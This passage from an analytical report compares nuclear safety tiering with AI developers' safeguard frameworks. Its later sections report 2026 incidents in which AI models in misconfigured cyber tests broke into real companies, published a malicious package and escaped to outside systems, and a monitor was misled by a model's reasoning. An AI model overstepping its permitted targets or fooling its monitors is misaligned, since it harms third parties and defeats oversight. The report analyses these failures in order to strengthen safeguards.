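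*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one, ransomware against smaller businesses. A language model playing five experts estimated them for the other eight, and one human expert reviewed the model's estimates. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected annual damage in seven of the nine cases.

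Where both groups estimated the same case, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and AI capabilities have advanced considerably since.

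A more basic problem for sorting safeguards is that the nine models assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so they include no refusal training, classifiers or monitoring to rank. The models could help estimate the number of campaigns and the damage, but not the failure probabilities of the layers.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include a factor for how a developer releases a model, such as through a public service or only to trusted users. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and choose the remaining values themselves as illustrations. They say the evidence is strongest for total cyber harm and weakest for the effect of release conditions, the factor that would account for safeguards. They found too little evidence to propose any number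 for biological misuse.

Their cyber model also neglects correlation between the stages of an attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities depend on each other, which could model this correlation. Describing real safeguards with a copula would still require data such as Yang's.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate likelihood and severity in bands that may span a factor of ten, which avoids false precision. Their workbook guides assessors from a system's capabilities through possible paths to harm and combines the results in a report card. The bands suit the current evidence, but in the example, a tenfold difference in the number of campaigns determines whether there is a low class at all, so an assessor who knew only the band could not sort the safeguards.

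### Assuming that a layer has failed

The pipe method ranks a component by the consequences of its failure. It also works for the invented safeguards, and it avoids the ceiling on RAW because the result does not depend on how likely the layer is to fail.

| Assumed failure | What remains | Chance of harm per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring | Refusal training, both classifiers | 0.0035 |
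| One classifier | Refusal training, monitoring, the other classifier | 0.007 |
| Refusal training | Monitoring, both classifiers | 0.007 |
| Refusal training and monitoring | Both classifiers | 0.0135 |
| Both classifiers | Refusal training, monitoring | 0.10 |
| Weight security | Nothing | 1 |

EPRI's limit for pipes, a conditional probability of 10⁻², would put weight security and the pair of classifiers in the high class. The developer could then relax assurance for refusal training or for monitoring, but not for both, because losing both would raise the probability of harm above the limit. The stricter 2009 limit of 10⁻⁴ would put every layer in the high class, because the probability of harm exceeds it even with all layers in place. The nuclear limits are only a starting point, and the developer would have to choose its own limit based on the harm at stake.

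The table still relies on estimates for the remaining layers, but a developer could measure those layers together. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a hired red team tries to get harmful requests answered while the safeguards are running. The developer records how much time each member needs. A second team tests account bans separately, and the developer adds the delay that bans would cause. Because the main test runs the other safeguards together, its result includes the effect of any shared failures, and nobody has to estimate them. Repeating the test with one layer switched off would show how much protection remains without that layer.

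The test measures effort rather than a probability of failure. Clymer and colleagues convert that effort into expected harm using a model of how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, then compare the result with an absolute limit. They describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They also use it to simulate a worst case, in which somebody finds a way past the safeguards and the AI system behaves as if it had none. With their illustrative numbers, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because the kind of attack they model takes a long time to prepare. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month therefore stays below the limit. They leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Restricting access also works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, so the plan does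 not cover stolen weights.

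## AI assurance tiers in use and the 2026 test-environment breaches

AI developers already grade their safety work in tiers, but they usually grade the whole model. They assess what a model could help someone do, and they hold all the safeguards around a more dangerous model to a higher standard. A nuclear plant owner instead assesses how much an individual component, such as a valve, matters to safety at that plant.

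### What the tiers attach to

Companies wrote three of the main schemes: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published guidance on evaluating safeguards against misuse.

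| Scheme | What sets the tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model's capability and, for one threshold, how it is used | A "strong argument" that a specified harm has not become much more likely |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model's capability, High or Critical | A measure of how well each safeguard works, a level it must reach, and an assessment of the remaining risk |
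| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model's capability | Security matched to the capability, and a structured safety argument before release |
| EU code, July 2025 | Mainly the model's capability, in tiers that each company defines | A justification that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | No tiers; the developer states what its safeguards must achieve | Tests of the safeguards against that statement, repeated after release |

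Anthropic's usage-based threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Its other thresholds concern help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, and the automation of research. The required argument becomes harder to make as the threat grows. It has to cover individuals and small teams for known weapons, and well-funded groups as well for novel ones. Anthropic doesn't quantify how strong the argument must be.

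Earlier versions of the policy were closer to a nuclear safety class with its list of special treatment requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy matched each capability level with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not implement them in time. Anthropic still maintains its ASL-3 protections, but it has dropped fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

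OpenAI comes closest to grading individual safeguards, because its staff must choose an efficacy threshold for each one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance. An efficacy threshold might require a classifier to block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and the level of assurance is how confident people are that it does. If a classifier blocks all 100 dangerous requests in a test, it could still miss up to about 3 percent of such requests, at 95 percent confidence.

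OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the EU code, has three capability tiers for each of several risks. It counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A safeguard could therefore matter under the first framework but fall outside the second.

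### Four break-ins during tests

To find out which tier a model belongs in, a developer has to test what it can do without its safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests without the classifiers that protect its released models.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four tests that went wrong. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

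- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. It gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
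- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic found three of these breaches in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs. By the time of that report, the company had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident, which Anthropic found in August.

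In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In cut-set terms, the isolation, the model's trained restraint, and the classifiers that would normally stop an attack all had to fail. Anthropic had switched the classifiers off, so once the misconfiguration defeated the isolation, only the model's training could prevent an attack.

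### Whether isolation was on the list

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and still shows them on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans list 17 kinds of security control, including decoy model weights and regular searches for listening devices. None involves sealing a test environment off from the internet. The closest item covers mistakes in cloud configuration, but it is meant to prevent a compromise of Anthropic's own systems.

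The same plans mention safety testing as a case where Anthropic might adjust its safeguards. Vetting the partner would compensate for this. But a trustworthy partner can still leave a network connection open, as Irregular did.

The July 2026 policy mentions monitoring and restricting AI systems inside Anthropic to prevent sabotage that would raise the odds of a global catastrophe. A break-in at one company during a test is far less serious, so isolation of a test environment was probably not on any safeguard list Anthropic had published, although its engineers relied on it.

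The test environment would have counted as a safeguard under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lists sandboxing, or running a model in a closed environment, among the company's technical safeguards. OpenAI's models still escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Listing a safeguard therefore does not ensure that it is strong enough for the models it has to contain.

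### A comparison with RISC-2

Network isolation at Anthropic resembles RISC-2 equipment, which lacks the safety-related label but is found to be significant to safety. The comparison is original to this report, but Anthropic observed in July that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and that such environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system.

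RISC-2 requires the kind of assurance that the test environments lacked. An owner who counts on a pump in a risk model must have a technical basis for expecting it to work and must monitor it. Anthropic counted on isolation when it switched off the classifiers, but neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic says that checking all the internet paths beforehand would have helped. The nuclear duties also cover important equipment in systems the owner hasn't sorted, and a contractor's network is in much the same position.

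The comparison is weaker on how anyone would have found the problem. A plant owner identifies RISC-2 equipment through a PRA. The nearest equivalent is the misuse model in the previous section, but that model starts with a person seeking harmful help, and no such person was involved in these tests. Isolation would not have appeared in the model, so it would have had no FV or RAW.

Analysts assume that pipes fail, and assuming the same of isolation would have been more useful. The model's training is then the only protection left. Anthropic has since tested that protection in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

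Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. But even a fiftieth of the Mythos 5 rate would exceed EPRI's limit of 10⁻² for pipes. A developer would need its own limit, since a break-in is much less serious than core damage, but isolation would have ranked high at any plausible limit.

### Which other layers would have caught the attacks

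Anthropic later ran several of its other safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents it had found.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that checks actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
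| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flags about half of the actions in the attack | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags the attack only because the model noticed and described the harm |

OpenAI reported a similar result for its own breach, the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, the company later tested its production safeguards and believes they would have prevented it. So both companies had suitable safeguards but were not using them in the tests.

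The 1 percent in the table reflects a common-cause failure in which one mistaken belief caused both Mythos 5's restraint and the monitor to fail. The monitor, also a Claude model, accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

Anthropic has also built monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and it says they reliably catch these attacks. Because it built them in response to the incidents, their success on transcripts of those incidents is weaker evidence than success on new transcripts would be.

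### A strict regime to relax from

To copy 10 CFR 50.69 as a whole, AI developers would need several things that US nuclear plants had before 2004. The most basic was a strict set of legal requirements that owners could later relax. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

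OpenAI's framework allows a different kind of relaxation, based on what competitors do. A nuclear plant owner may not skip a leak test because another owner has stopped doing them, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the competitor.

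The best case for tiering AI safeguards this way rests on recent law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act impose obligations on the largest developers, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet them. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are fairly concrete, and the company says it will keep them at least as robust as they are now. They could serve as the baseline for sorting Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse. But under the EU code each company defines its own tiers, so companies would have no common baseline.

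### A risk model that outsiders have reviewed

A nuclear owner has to tell the NRC what outside reviewers found in its PRA. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes the remaining risk from each threat. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is adequate.

Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would consider important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check only whether the company followed its own procedures.

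The investigation of the four incidents shows that reviews could be much better. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, obtained wide access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks. Reviewers with that access could examine a risk model of a developer's safeguards in ordinary operation. The developer would have to build the model first, and Anthropic's policy requires only an argument about risk, not a calculation of how layers of safeguards fail together.

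### Ordinary practice beneath the low tier

When an owner moves a valve to RISC-3, it can buy one made to an ordinary industrial standard. Similar standards exist for an AI developer's security controls. OpenAI aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and has outside evaluations under SOC 2, a common auditing scheme. A developer that dropped its extra checks on a low-ranked access control could still rely on a reasonable commercial standard.

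Refusal training, misuse classifiers, and the environments in which developers train and test models have no standard of comparable age. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

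Anthropic had no common rules for outside testers until August 2026, so if it had put test environments in a low tier that spring, ordinary practice would have offered them little protection.

### Failure data that reveal decline

AI developers are better placed to supply data than anything else 10 CFR 50.69 depends on. Anthropic eventually screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. By comparison, sixty nuclear plant valves produce 720 test results in three years.

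A developer can also restart a model from any point in a transcript and change what it sees, whereas a nuclear plant operator cannot rerun a real accident with one valve changed. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and found that stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, while an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

But the records helped only once someone searched them for the right thing, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's pre-release tests also did not predict the behaviour, because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

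A decision about Mythos 5 shows how a decline in alignment can escape notice. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. It gave one version impossible tasks and rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't complete them and stopping. The other version, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable.

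Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, it scored biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

Leaving out the tasks went further than relaxing assurance, since it removed part of the safeguard itself. Still, the reasoning resembles that used for RISC-3. The company accepted a reduction because its measurements showed no clear decline, but they were not sensitive enough to rule one out.

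### A system that changes slowly

Nuclear plant owners typically have three to four years between required reviews of how they sort components. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

OpenAI had even less time to adjust. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. The 2025 framework had not set a safeguard standard for that tier and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI specified one.

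OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

Results from one model are also a poor guide to the next. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful runs was 22 percent for Opus 4.7, 39 percent for Opus 4.8, 82 percent for Mythos 5 and 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate for Mythos 5 was 3.7 times that for Opus 4.7, which is more than the factor of 3 at the low end of the whole-class test. The increase came from a change of model, without any decision to relax assurance.

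A developer could sort the safeguards that outlast a particular model, such as access controls and network isolation, once and re-sort the rest at each release. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. However, the importance of even a stable safeguard depends on the model. An open network connection matters much more if the model can break into other systems. OpenAI now applies its strictest security to work involving Astra or its cyber models and to other cyber-related work, so a model's capability helps determine how secure its environment must be.

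### Using tiers only to raise assurance

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by using the ranking as Finnish owners do, mainly to find items that deserve more attention. A mistaken ranking would then not remove any protection. The developer could list the layers, assume each one fails in turn, and strengthen any whose loss would leave too little protection.

The companies' responses to the 2026 breaches mostly follow this pattern. Anthropic now requires outside testers to isolate cyber tests by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins. OpenAI has designed its network controls so that one compromised program does not by itself give a model internet access.

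The main objection is that assurance takes computing power and staff. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If assurance can never be lowered, each new safeguard takes reviewers' time away from the others, and important warnings may get less attention. Stronger restrictions also block useful work. OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

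Appendix T suggests one way to allow reductions later, which is to wait for experience with an earlier system of the same design. That would suit a network control that stays the same for years, but rarely a safeguard inside a model, because the developer will often replace the model before enough experience accumulates.

A strict ban on reducing safeguards would also rule out the tests that determine a model's tier, since those require switching safeguards off. The ban would probably exempt testing, but the break-ins happened in tests that already ran without the usual safeguards. A safer rule would let a developer switch off a safeguard only after naming the layer that replaces it and checking that this layer works. Anthropic's new requirements for isolated tests come close to this. For tests that need the internet, the company says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they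 can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.
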